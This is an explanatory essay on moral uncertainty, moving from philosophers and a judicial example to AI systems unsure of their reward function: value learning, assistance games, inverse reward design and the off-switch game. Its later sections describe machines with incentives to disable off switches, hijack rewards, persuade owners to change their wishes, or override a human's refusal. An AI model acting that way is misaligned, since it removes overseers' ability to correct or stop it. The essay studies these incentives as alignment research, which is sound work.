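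Hedden's view also creates a problem for Olsen. Hedden says that if moral truths can be known by reasoning alone, everyone's evidence entails them. The true moral theory would then have an evidential probability of 1 for everyone, so taking expectations with evidential probabilities would mean following the true theory, which is close to what Harman recommends. Using credences instead would avoid this, but the rule might then approve of the father's refusal.

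### Sepielli's replies

Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, uses what he calls epistemic probabilities, which people mention when they express their credences. "There is a small chance that lying is always wrong" expresses the speaker's credence but isn't about the speaker's mind, just as "It's raining" isn't about what the speaker believes. Sepielli can therefore say that the father's view has a probability of about zero, however confident the father is.

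This lets us criticise the father, but it doesn't help him choose better. Sepielli admits that he is expressing his own credence when he gives the figure. The father would express a different one and would still refuse to teach his daughter.

Sepielli's argument about trying is better. If you want to do what you have most reason to do but don't know what that is, the most you can aim for is your best try. You can't use the rule "Follow the true theory" to work out how to try, because you don't know which theory is true. Sepielli suspects that his critics also weigh the competing views when they are seriously unsure about something important.

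Sepielli still wants to keep something of Harman's position, since believing that a bad argument is good doesn't make it good. So he separates two orders of subjective rightness. The first depends on the true moral theory and the probabilities of the facts, and the second on the probabilities of moral theories. An act can be right in one order and wrong in the other, with no overall verdict. He thinks agents don't need one because they never experience a conflict between the orders. Someone certain of a theory follows it, while someone uncertain can only use the second order.

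Sepielli (2016) also rejects the charge of fetishism. He denies that hedging has to involve a concern with rightness as such, and that this concern is bad. He adds that the quality of someone's motives isn't relevant in the way his critics need to whether moral uncertainty affects what she should do. This last point seems right. The cook might serve the stew because she dreads hurting the crabs or because she wants a clear conscience, but neither motive affects which dinner she ought to serve.

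### Doubting the expectation rule itself

Sepielli's appeal to trying leads to a regress. He thinks you can't guide your actions by a norm while you are consciously unsure of it. But someone who is unsure which moral theory is right may also be unsure whether to choose by expected rightness or follow her favourite theory. She then needs a rule for choosing between those rules, and she may be unsure of that one too.

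He replies that she can become certain what to do without becoming certain which rule is correct. Suppose the favourite-theory rule gives act A a score of 10 and act B −10, and the expectation rule reverses these scores. If she is 90 per cent confident in the expectation rule, following the more probable rule means doing B. Taking an expectation across the two rules also favours B, by 8 to −8. Even if she cannot settle which act is best, she may find that A and B are both better than every other option, which gives her some guidance.

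But the levels don't have to agree. Suppose instead that she is 60 per cent confident in the favourite-theory rule, on which A is better by 2, and 40 per cent confident in the expectation rule, on which B is better by 10. A is better on the more probable rule, but B has the higher expectation across the rules because 0.4 × 10 is more than 0.6 × 2. If she has the same doubts at every level, moving to a higher level will never settle the matter.

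She could instead stop at a fixed rule. This takes less time and doesn't require her to compare stakes between rules, which may be even harder to justify than comparing them between theories. But following a bad rule won't show her that it is bad. A sensible compromise is to go up a level only when the rules she takes seriously disagree about the choice at hand, and to stop once they agree or time runs out. She probably doesn't have to be certain of this policy to be guided by it, though Sepielli might disagree. People follow maps they suspect are out of date, and it is hard to believe that they must first be certain of some principle about maps.

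Defenders of the favourite-theory rule sometimes cite the regress as a reason not to weigh theories at all. Cox (2023), in *The Uncertain Judge*, calls this "something of a cop-out". The same regress arises when expected utility is used to handle ordinary risks, and people have still found it worthwhile to improve their methods for handling them.

### Judges and *Brown v. Board of Education*

In her article, Cox asks what judges should do when they are unsure which theory of judging is correct. She uses "jurisprudence" to mean a theory of how judges ought, all things considered, to decide cases. As a first attempt, she proposes that judges maximise expected judicial rightness, with the expectation taken across jurisprudences.

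Her main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down racial segregation in public schools. To do so, the Court had to abandon the "separate but equal" doctrine from *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). Several justices thought segregation was indefensible but worried that they had no proper legal basis for ending it.

Cox imagines two judges, Hector and Diomedes, who consider three deliberately simplified theories. On common law constitutionalism, a court may abandon a precedent that has proved unworkable or that later cases have eroded. On originalism, it should follow the original understanding of the Constitution and rarely overturn precedents. On natural law, it must abandon precedents that are seriously immoral. The judges agree about the scores but have different credences:

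| | Common law | Originalism | Natural law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon *Plessy* | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Follow *Plessy* | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Hector's credence | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Diomedes's credence | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

For Hector, abandoning *Plessy* has an expected rightness of (0.7 × 8) + (0.1 × 3) + (0.2 × 10) = 7.9, and following it has 2. For Diomedes, abandoning it has 4.7 and following it has 4.6. Diomedes should therefore vote to end segregation, although the theory he thinks most likely favors upholding it. Cox hopes this counts as a success.

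Hector's result would reverse only if a point on originalism were worth more than twenty points on the other theories. But he didn't need the calculation, because abandoning *Plessy* is already the right choice under his favourite theory.

The rule makes a difference only for Diomedes, and very small changes to the inputs would reverse his result. Cox notes that if originalism scored following *Plessy* at 7 instead of 6, that option would win by 5.3 to 4.7. Moving one percentage point of Diomedes's credence from natural law to originalism would also reverse the result, as would making each point on originalism's scale count for 5 per cent more.

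Cox supplies the theories, the scores and the credences, and she openly says that the numbers are made up. She assumes that rightness comes in degrees, that each theory ranks all the options, and that the theories share a scale. She argues that the scores could mean something, because we might be able to judge the relative sizes of the gaps between options within one theory. For example, we might judge that ending segregation with an immediate remedy is better than ending it and postponing the remedy, but that either is much better than upholding it.

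But the calculation includes only two options, so each theory contributes one gap between them: 6 points on common law constitutionalism, 3 on originalism and 10 on natural law. How these gaps compare depends entirely on the assumed common scale.

The example is also in tension with another part of the article. Cox says that a jurisprudence on which judges should have upheld school segregation is a nonstarter, but originalism, as she defines it in the example, recommends upholding it. A judge who agreed with her would give originalism no credence, and the other two theories both recommend abandoning *Plessy*.

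Cox claims only that the method could justify the justices' votes without requiring them to change their theories, not that they reasoned this way. She also doesn't defend the method as the right solution. Her example shows how judges could depart from their favourite theories, but it doesn't show that Diomedes should do so.

### Checking a claimed application

Some writers quickly draw practical conclusions from moral uncertainty. The Uehiro Centre's *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), a blog post, calls the implications "pretty clear" in several cases. For example, it argues that we ought not to kill animals for food, because if this is wrong, it is about as wrong as murder, and doing so has no comparable moral benefit.

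MacAskill and Ord apply the rule cautiously to charity. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries who fail to give much of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. MacAskill and Ord estimate that it costs about $3,400 to do as much good as saving a child's life. They think it would be wrong to refuse to pay that much even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but they are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. They conclude that someone with at least a 10 per cent credence in Singer's view should give, while someone with less than 1 per cent may perhaps keep the money. They don't settle what people in between should do, but those people now know that the answer depends on their credence in Singer's view.

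A reader can ask the following about any claimed application:

1. How far would the credences have to move to reverse the verdict? In the crab dinner, the cook's credence in the theory that counts all suffering would have to fall from 49 per cent to about 9. For Diomedes, one percentage point is enough.
2. How far would the exchange rate between the theories have to move? The cook should still serve the stew if a point on her second theory is worth only a fifth of a point on her first. Diomedes's verdict can't survive a change of 5 per cent.
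3. Would the favourite-theory rule have given the same answer? If so, as with Hector, taking the expectation made no difference to the choice.
4. Does the verdict survive when we add plausible options and theories that the author left out? The argument about meat would be weaker for someone who takes seriously the view that it is good to raise animals that have happy lives, even if we later eat them.
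5. Did the author settle on the numbers before knowing what they would recommend? The dinner fails this test, because its scores were invented to illustrate the rule.
6. Would the author have accepted the opposite verdict if the numbers had favoured it? If Diomedes's totals had been the other way round, Cox would hardly have advised him to uphold segregation. She would have had good reason to change the numbers, but then her judgement about segregation would be guiding the calculation.

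## Restating the rule for a machine unsure of its objective

A judge who finds the result of a calculation unacceptable can revise her numbers. Nobody can do this when a machine acts on the result immediately, so the machine's builder has to decide beforehand how it should handle doubt about its objective.

Builders usually give a machine its objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to what the machine does or brings about, and design the machine to maximise the total. A builder who is unsure which function is correct can supply several candidates, R₁ to Rₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ that sum to 1. The expected reward of an act a is p₁R₁(a) + … + pₙRₙ(a). This is the formula for expected rightness with reward functions in place of moral theories.

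### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this kind in a 2011 paper, "Learning What to Value". According to *Value learning*, a wiki article on the idea, Dewey thought that simple reinforcement learning was not enough. A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and some ways of doing so may have little to do with what its builders wanted. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* mentions the extreme case of an agent hijacking its own reward function.

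Dewey's alternative was to give the agent many possible utility functions, which here do the job of candidate reward functions, and a rule for how evidence bears on them. Let h be a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and u one of the candidates. The agent scores each action a that it could take next as follows:

Score of a = Σₕ P(h | a) × [Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)]

The part in square brackets is the expected value of one history. It weights the history's value under each candidate by how probable that candidate would be after everything observed in the history. For example, in a history where the owner throws out the chairs the agent has painted, candidates that favour painted chairs get little weight. The outer sum then weights each history's expected value by how likely the history is to follow from the action.

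### Assistance games

Dewey's agent needs to know what counts as evidence about its objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a source of evidence by adding a person to the model. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out from someone's behaviour what reward function they are maximising. In the cooperative version, which many researchers now call an assistance game, a human and a robot act together. The game consists of:

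- a set of world states;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of reward parameters, where each parameter θ picks out one candidate reward function;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and θ;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
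- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The human knows θ and the robot doesn't. Both see the current state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The robot therefore has a reason to learn about θ, and the human has a reason to teach the robot, though neither is written into the rules of the game. The robot's objective is always to get the human what she wants, so learning that she wants coffee in the morning doesn't make it want coffee itself.

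In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human needs office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below ⅓, and the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and ⅓, with an average of ⅙. The expected reward is then 75 for making 90 staples, 50 for making 50 of each, and 15 for making 90 paperclips.

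The human may do better by making something other than what she likes best. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she ignored the robot she would make two staples. But the robot might then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She can make one of each instead, giving up 0.02 to avoid that loss of 4.1. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that only maximised the human's own reward.

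The cook with her crabs has no such help. Nobody who already knows which moral theory is true is choosing examples for her benefit.

### How the moral rules translate

With these definitions, we can match most of the earlier terms to something in the machine:

| For a person with moral doubts | For a machine unsure of its objective |
|---|---|
| Moral theory | Candidate reward function |
| Choiceworthiness of an act on a theory | Reward for the act on a candidate |
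| Credence in a theory | Posterior probability of a candidate |
| Expected rightness | Expected reward |
| Favourite-theory rule | Planning for the likeliest reward function |
| Expected wrongness | Expected regret |
| Intertheoretic comparison | Relative scale of the candidates |

A candidate's posterior probability is its probability given the machine's evidence. Regret is the reward the machine would have collected if it had known the correct function, minus the reward it collects.

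Regret therefore corresponds to wrongness, when wrongness is measured by how far an act falls short of the best one available. The earlier proof about shortfalls applies here too, so minimising expected regret and maximising expected reward lead to the same acts, provided the machine's choice doesn't affect the probabilities.

To see the rules at work, suppose that a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a lawn or go the long way round by the road. This example is invented. The robot gives a probability of 0.9 to a "speed" function, on which its owner just wants the parcel quickly, and 0.1 to a "lawn" function, on which she minds about the grass:

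| | Speed (0.9) | Lawn (0.1) | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −5 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| Long way | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.8 |

The shortcut has 0.5 more expected reward than the long way and 0.5 less expected regret. Planning for the most likely reward function also selects the shortcut, but it would do so even if the shortcut's reward under the lawn function were −1,000. Maximising expected reward would select the long way if that reward were just −11.

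### Why uncertainty alone doesn't make a machine cautious

Under this rule, being unsure of its objective does not by itself make a machine careful, though it is natural to expect that it would. The unsure robot will always make the same choice as a second robot that is certain the shortcut is worth 8.5 and the long way 8.

This holds for any set of candidate reward functions. Their average is the function R̄(a) = p₁R₁(a) + … + pₙRₙ(a), which gives the expected reward of each act a, so ranking acts by expected reward is the same as ranking them by R̄. The result extends to plans with many steps if the probabilities stay the same throughout, because the expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards at each step. If evidence might arrive halfway, the robot can plan to do one thing if it learns that the owner minds about the grass and another if it learns that she doesn't, and it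 is then no longer maximising a single average function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this for a robot that has finished learning and acts alone. Its best policy is to maximise reward for the average value of θ. In the AI Alignment Forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) used the same point to correct the intuition about caution. He argued that caution should depend on how much the agent expects to learn about its objective, rather than on how unsure it is now. Rohin Shah, who researches reward learning, agreed in a reply that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is still something to learn.

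So a robot can believe there is a 10 per cent chance that it is about to ruin a lawn its owner cares about, and drive on as confidently as if it had no doubts. The average function takes account of how bad the damage might be, just as expected rightness does for the cook, but the doubt has no further effect on what the robot does. The same is true of people who maximise expected rightness and have no prospect of learning more about morality.

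Expecting to learn its objective later can change what a machine should do now, even if it can't speed up the learning. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a machine that will learn its true reward function later but can't learn anything about it before then. Its best policy trades off expected reward against keeping the ability to do well on a range of candidate reward functions.

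For example, suppose a robot will learn at noon whether its owner wants a table painted or varnished, and it assigns a 60 per cent probability to paint. Painting now is worth 10 if she wants paint and 0 if she doesn't, so its expected reward is 6. Sanding first leaves less time for the finish, so applying the right one will be worth only 8. But the robot will then know which finish is right, so sanding has an expected reward of 8, and the robot should sand first. Without the message, sanding would be worth only 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and the robot should start painting. The message may also depend on whether the robot asks for it, or on whether a person tries to switch the robot off, and those cases need separate treatment.

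### The return of the exchange rate

Now double every number on the lawn function. The shortcut scores −10 on it and the long way 16:

Shortcut: (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −10) = 8

Long way: (0.9 × 8) + (0.1 × 16) = 8.8

The robot should now take the long way. But an owner whose wishes match the lawn function would make the same choices, even between gambles, as one whose wishes match that function with every value doubled. Choices identify a reward function only up to its scale and zero point, and whether the robot should cross the grass depends on the scale. With these numbers, it should switch to the long way once a point on the lawn function is worth more than about 1.4 points on the speed function.

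The zero point causes no trouble here, because adding a constant to one candidate raises the expected reward of every act equally.

We can recover the scale of a person's rewards from her mistakes only if we already know how reliably she chooses. Researchers often assume that people choose imperfectly and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In a common model, the odds that someone chooses one option over another are e raised to the power β × g, where g is the difference in reward and β measures how reliably she chooses. If the owner goes round the lawn nine times out of ten, β × g is about 2.2. This fits a difference of 13 with a β of 0.17, but it fits a difference of 26 with a β of 0.085 just as well.

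In the office supplies example, a designer can settle the scale by making the reward per paperclip and the reward per staple always add up to 1, which seems a harmless way of writing down the human's preferences. Suppose the robot thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the robot should make 50 of each, which has an expected worth of 50, rather than 90 of either, which has an expected worth of 45.

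If we measure the same preferences in staples, a paperclip is worth either one ninth of a staple or nine staples, for an average of about 4.56. The robot should then make 90 paperclips, worth about 410 staples, since 50 of each is worth only about 278. If we measure in paperclips instead, it should make 90 staples. Its beliefs about what the human would choose are the same in all three cases.

The landowner had the same difficulty with his marsh, and a shared unit may help here too. If the doubt is about one person, the designer might use ten minutes of that person's time as the unit. *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty*, which applies the philosophers' proposals to learning agents, notes that ethical reward functions combine into one weighted function if they are comparable on a shared scale.

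### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, some of whom had developed the assistance game, tried to make a robot treat its reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well on the dirt and grass she has in mind. The robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about, and her function gives the lava an arbitrary score.

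The robot should ask which true objectives would have made Alice's function a sensible one to write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a given function, the proxy, to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the environment she was designing for:

P(proxy | true function) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible true function, given the proxy. Because the training environment has no lava, functions that differ only in how they score lava would have led to the same behaviour there. Alice's proxy therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, even if it assigns lava a precise score.

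The researchers tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and in the test maps 5 per cent of the cells were lava. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, so a robot that relied on the wrong sensor would head straight for the lava. In both versions, robots that reasoned about the designer entered lava cells less often than robots that took the proxy literally.

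In a harder version, the robot received only 50 numbers for each cell and had no separate indicator for lava. The method worked nearly as well when the designer fitted her reward directly to those numbers. All the robots did worse when she instead used a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could misclassify lava as the target.

The robots' caution, however, came from an additional rule. Each robot drew a sample of possible reward functions and chose the route that did best on the least favourable of them, rather than maximising expected reward. If a robot that thought lava equally likely to be good or bad by the same amount had maximised expected reward, it would have given lava an average score of 0 and driven through it as though it were neutral ground. According to the paper's appendix, planning for the expectation would ignore the uncertainty the robot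 had worked out.

A worst-case rule is also sensitive to adding a constant to every score on one function, which didn't affect the choice under the expectation rule. In the lawn example, the worst result of the shortcut is −5 and the worst result of the long way is 8, so the robot takes the long way. Adding 20 to both scores on the lawn function leaves the owner's preferences the same, but the shortcut now scores 10 or 15 and the long way 8 or 28. The worst results are then 10 and 8, so the robot crosses the lawn.

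The candidates therefore need a common reference point as well as a common scale. The researchers tried several and got the best results by setting the average behaviour from training to 0 on every candidate, though they expected the best choice to vary with the situation. Regret also provides a reference point, because the best available act always has a regret of 0. In the lawn example, the largest possible regret is 13 for the shortcut and 2 for the long way, whatever constant we add.

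Lavaland is a convincing but small demonstration. The simulated rewards were weighted sums of features, and the method can't find the true reward function unless it is among the candidates. The robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would steer around a giant pot of gold as carefully as it does lava. The researchers hoped later systems would ask the designer instead.

### Work since 2017

Later researchers have tried to make the probabilities more reliable and the games larger. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider a machine that has learned two conflicting reward functions from different sources. If its models of both sources were reliable, it could multiply the two likelihoods. But the conflict suggests that at least one model is wrong, so they recommend using a broader distribution over reward functions. They assume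 the machine will then maximise expected reward, so if it can learn nothing more, the broader distribution can affect its choice only by changing the expected reward of each action.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) gives two reasons why developers have made so little use of assistance games. Planning under uncertainty about rewards takes a great deal of computation, and the machine needs a model of how people will respond to it. The paper shows that such games can still be solved in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone construct a building without being told what it is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyses repeated games in which every round has a new objective.

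Training from human feedback, a common way of aligning language models, usually involves less uncertainty than this. Developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to score well on it. Relying on one fitted model resembles planning for the most likely reward function. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, a talk on joint work with Debangshu Banerjee, Gopalan (2024) examined how robust the process is and argued for taking uncertainty into account.

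### Where the comparison with moral doubt breaks down

*Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares a value-learning machine to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. He follows his best guess while learning more about her. This comparison describes an assistance game well and shows why the table of equivalents is only a partial guide.

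The friend's needs are a fact about her. Similarly, the intentions of a machine's designers or users may determine its correct objective, and if the owner stops caring about her lawn, the correct reward function changes. But most philosophers who discuss moral uncertainty assume that a moral theory is true or false whatever anybody intends, so on their view nobody can make Kantianism true by changing their mind about lying.

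The designer also has the authority to settle comparisons that nobody can settle for moral theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky's online article *Moral Uncertainty* describes an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if he didn't. Whoever wrote that rule chose one currency for both cases, so the agent is uncertain only about history. A designer could likewise stipulate what a point on the lawn function is worth. But the stipulation may not match what the owner cares about, and the machine would have no way to detect the mismatch.

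Sometimes the weights measure how many people endorse a moral theory rather than how likely it is to be correct. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) use the framework of moral uncertainty to combine the values of a whole society. Each moral theory assigns numbers to acts, its credence is roughly the share of people who endorse it, and the combined result becomes the machine's reward function. The arithmetic is the same as before, but a credence of 0.7 now means that 70 per cent of people hold the view. This may divide influence fairly, but the share of people who hold a view is weak evidence of whether it is true.

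Szabo and Modgil also want a theory's weight to depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a besieged country can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. The robot can't forecast well how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil give utilitarianism less weight when scoring the insulin option. They show that the robot can then choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that saving the insulin scores 10 on utilitarianism and 2 on a rule-based theory, while saving the patient scores 9 and 1. If utilitarianism has a weight of 0.1 for the insulin and 0.5 for the patient, and the rule-based theory has the remaining weight, the totals are 2.8 and 5. The robot saves the patient, although both theories score saving the insulin higher.

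They regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when we combine the groups, and they don't necessarily consider it a fault. It still seems better to avoid it. Doubt about the blockade is doubt about the facts, so the robot can lower the number of lives it expects the insulin to save and keep the weights of the theories the same. The rule will then always choose an act that is better on every theory.

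A person's wishes may also be indeterminate. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function someone has from uncertainty about whether she has one at all. If Isaiah Berlin was right that some values are incommensurable, a person torn between her career and her family may have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. A machine that assigned a probability to each possible rate would then misdescribe her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore argues for preferences that leave some options unranked.

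Even if she has a definite utility function, her behaviour may not reveal it. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. We rule out the second explanation because of what we assume about people, and the machine needs similar assumptions before it can learn anything. *Reward learning summary* describes the remaining work as closer to defining human values than to discovering them.

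Finally, a machine can change the wishes it is supposed to satisfy. *How to judge moral learning failure* warns that a superintelligent AI could convince people to value practically anything. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) studies when agents that learn their values have a reason to interfere with that learning, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

The problem can arise in Dewey's formula because the probabilities of the candidates depend on the history, which the agent helps to choose. Suppose a household robot can earn at most 5 if its owner wants a tidy garden and 50 if she wants gravel. If it treats whatever she says next month as good evidence, it does best by spending the month persuading her to say "gravel". A better rule would treat her answer as weak evidence if the robot's own persuasion produced it. But sometimes persuasion really changes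 what she wants, and then it is unclear whether her old or new wishes should count. People can also talk themselves into believing a moral theory, but that changes only their credence in it, not whether it is true.

### Doing what is right and doing what people want

These differences mostly disappear if the machine's objective is morality itself. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a proposal he calls "moral rightness", which is to build an AI with the goal of doing what is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to find out what that is. The designers then wouldn't have to settle ethics first. One drawback is that there may be no moral truths for the AI to find. Another is that morality may require something most people would hate, such as giving up our own future for the sake of beings who could be happier than we are.

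For such a machine, the candidates in the table are moral theories. Suppose the cook has a kitchen robot with her credences and her scores. If its goal is to do what is right, it should serve the stew, and it has the same difficulties with exchange rates and absolute prohibitions as she does. It should boil the crabs if its goal is instead to give her friend what he wants. It may then be unsure whether he really likes crab, but he can tell it.

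Wishes are therefore easier to learn about than morality, but they are a worse guide when a choice affects third parties. A robot that serves the friend takes the crabs into account only if he cares about them. A robot that assisted the father who won't teach his daughter to drive, and had perfect information about his wishes, would also refuse to teach her. The robot that aims at rightness might do better, but only if its builders gave it sensible starting probabilities for moral theories.

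The two goals can also coincide. If the cook tells her robot to do whatever is right, she wants it to answer the moral question, and knowing her wishes perfectly would leave it as uncertain as she is about what is right.

Bostrom also discusses a compromise in which the AI does what humanity would want on ideal reflection, as long as it is morally permissible. That condition is hard to apply when the machine is unsure what is right, because nearly every act has some chance of being wrong. If the machine could choose only acts with the least expected wrongness, people's wishes would do little more than break ties. A looser limit would leave more room for what people want, but the builders would have to decide how much expected wrongness to accept, and to state that limit they would need a common scale for the moral theories.

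## Deciding when the machine should act, ask or accept shutdown

If a machine can never resolve its uncertainty about which reward function is right, it maximises the average of the candidates, and the uncertainty has no further effect on what it does. But if somebody can resolve the uncertainty, the machine has to decide whether the answer is worth waiting for, and whether to obey if told to stop.

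Suppose, in an invented case, that a gardening robot is about to fell an old pear tree. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its owner wants the tree gone, in which case felling it is worth 50. If she wants to keep the tree, felling it is worth −80. The robot can fell the tree, switch itself off, or ask her and do what she says. Assume for now that she always answers correctly:

Fell: (0.7 × 50) + (0.3 × −80) = 11

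Switch off: 0

Ask: (0.7 × 50) + (0.3 × 0) = 35

Asking is better than felling by 24, the expected damage that her "no" would prevent (0.3 × 80). So the robot should ask as long as the combined harm from the delay and from bothering her is less than 24.

Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out a general result that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If E ranges over the things an agent might learn and f over her options, then:

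Σ P(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f)

The left side is the expected utility of learning first and then choosing the best option, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. Learning first can't be worse in expectation, because the agent can still do whatever she would have done without learning. The proof assumes that learning doesn't itself reduce her utility or change her options or goals. It also assumes that she maximises expected utility and is certain to update her beliefs by conditionalisation, which means replacing the probability of each claim with its probability given the evidence.

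### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it usually achieves less when it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a small example. A learner called the child gets reward from its own activity and from caring for a supervisor called the mother, who can interrupt that activity. With the paper's settings, the child does best by switching the mother off if the reward for care is less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own activity.

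Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether a robot's uncertainty about the objective would remove its incentive to disable its off switch. In their game, an act has some value U to a human, who knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and its goal is to maximize the value the human gets.

1. The robot either acts at once, bypassing the human, or switches itself off, or proposes the act and waits.
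2. If it acts at once, she gets U. If it switches itself off, she gets 0.
3. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead, which gives her U, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead only if U is at least 0. Waiting therefore gives her whichever is larger, U or 0, and its expected value satisfies the following inequality:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The value of max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0. So waiting, which is worth the average of max(U, 0), is at least as good as acting, which is worth the average of U, and switching off, which is worth 0. Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to the act being good and some to it being bad. For the pear tree, the inequality is 35 ≥ 11.

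The robot has a reason to wait for the human's decision only if that decision depends on U. Suppose the switch were instead controlled by something unrelated to U, such as lightning, which leaves the robot on with probability q. Waiting would then be worth q × E[U], which can't be more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot that thought its owner's decision was also unrelated to U would therefore have no reason to wait for it.

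### Overseers who make mistakes

The owner might misunderstand the question, or say yes out of politeness. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. Then asking is worth:

0.7 × (1 − e) × 50 + 0.3 × e × (−80) = 35 − 59e

This is better than felling the tree at once only if e is below 24/59, or about 0.41. If she is wrong half the time, her answer is no better than a coin toss, so asking is worth 5.5, halfway between the values of felling and switching off.

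The value of asking also depends on the robot's confidence. If p is the probability that she wants the tree gone, felling is worth 130p − 80 and asking a perfect overseer is worth 50p. When p is above about 0.62, felling is better than switching off, so asking adds 80(1 − p) over the robot's best option without asking.

| Probability that felling is good | Fell | Ask a perfect overseer | Gain from asking | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
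|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 | 35 | 24 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 45 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 48.7 | 49.5 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| 0.999 | 49.87 | 49.95 | 0.08 | 0.0016 |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure should still ask if its owner is always right and asking has no downside. But it should cut down the tree without asking if the downside of asking is greater than 0.8, or if she gets such questions wrong more than about one time in sixty.

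Neth makes the same point with an example adapted from Russell, in which an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking therefore has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is perfectly reliable. If her answer misrepresents what she wants more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

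Neth notes that Rob still meets all of Good's conditions, so he never prefers to avoid learning what Alice says, but he does prefer not to be bound by it. If her error rate is 2 per cent and she says no, booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, so Rob would hear her answer and book the hotel anyway.

In the game generally, asking and obeying has a different result from acting without asking only when the human says no. So obeying is better exactly when the machine, having heard the "no", would expect the act to do more harm than good. Under this rule, a machine never commits to obeying a refusal that it would still expect to be mistaken.

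Sometimes we want the robot, Rob, to ignore the human, Alice, when she tries to switch him off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But Neth points out that whether Rob is sensible to ignore Alice depends on his starting probabilities. The off-switch game was attractive because designers find it hard to write down the correct reward function, and the correct probabilities for people's preferences are presumably just as hard to write down.

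Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for the gain from waiting when the human is only roughly rational. They assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Gain = σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how fast, on average, the human's chance of approving rises with U. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 50 and the human never errs. The first term is then about 19.55 and the second about 4.21, so waiting adds the difference, 15.34. If she pressed the switch at random, responsiveness would be 0 and waiting could only do harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

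If the machine has no uncertainty, it has no reason to defer to a human who is even slightly unreliable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) explains that the value of deferring is then a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the better of the two.

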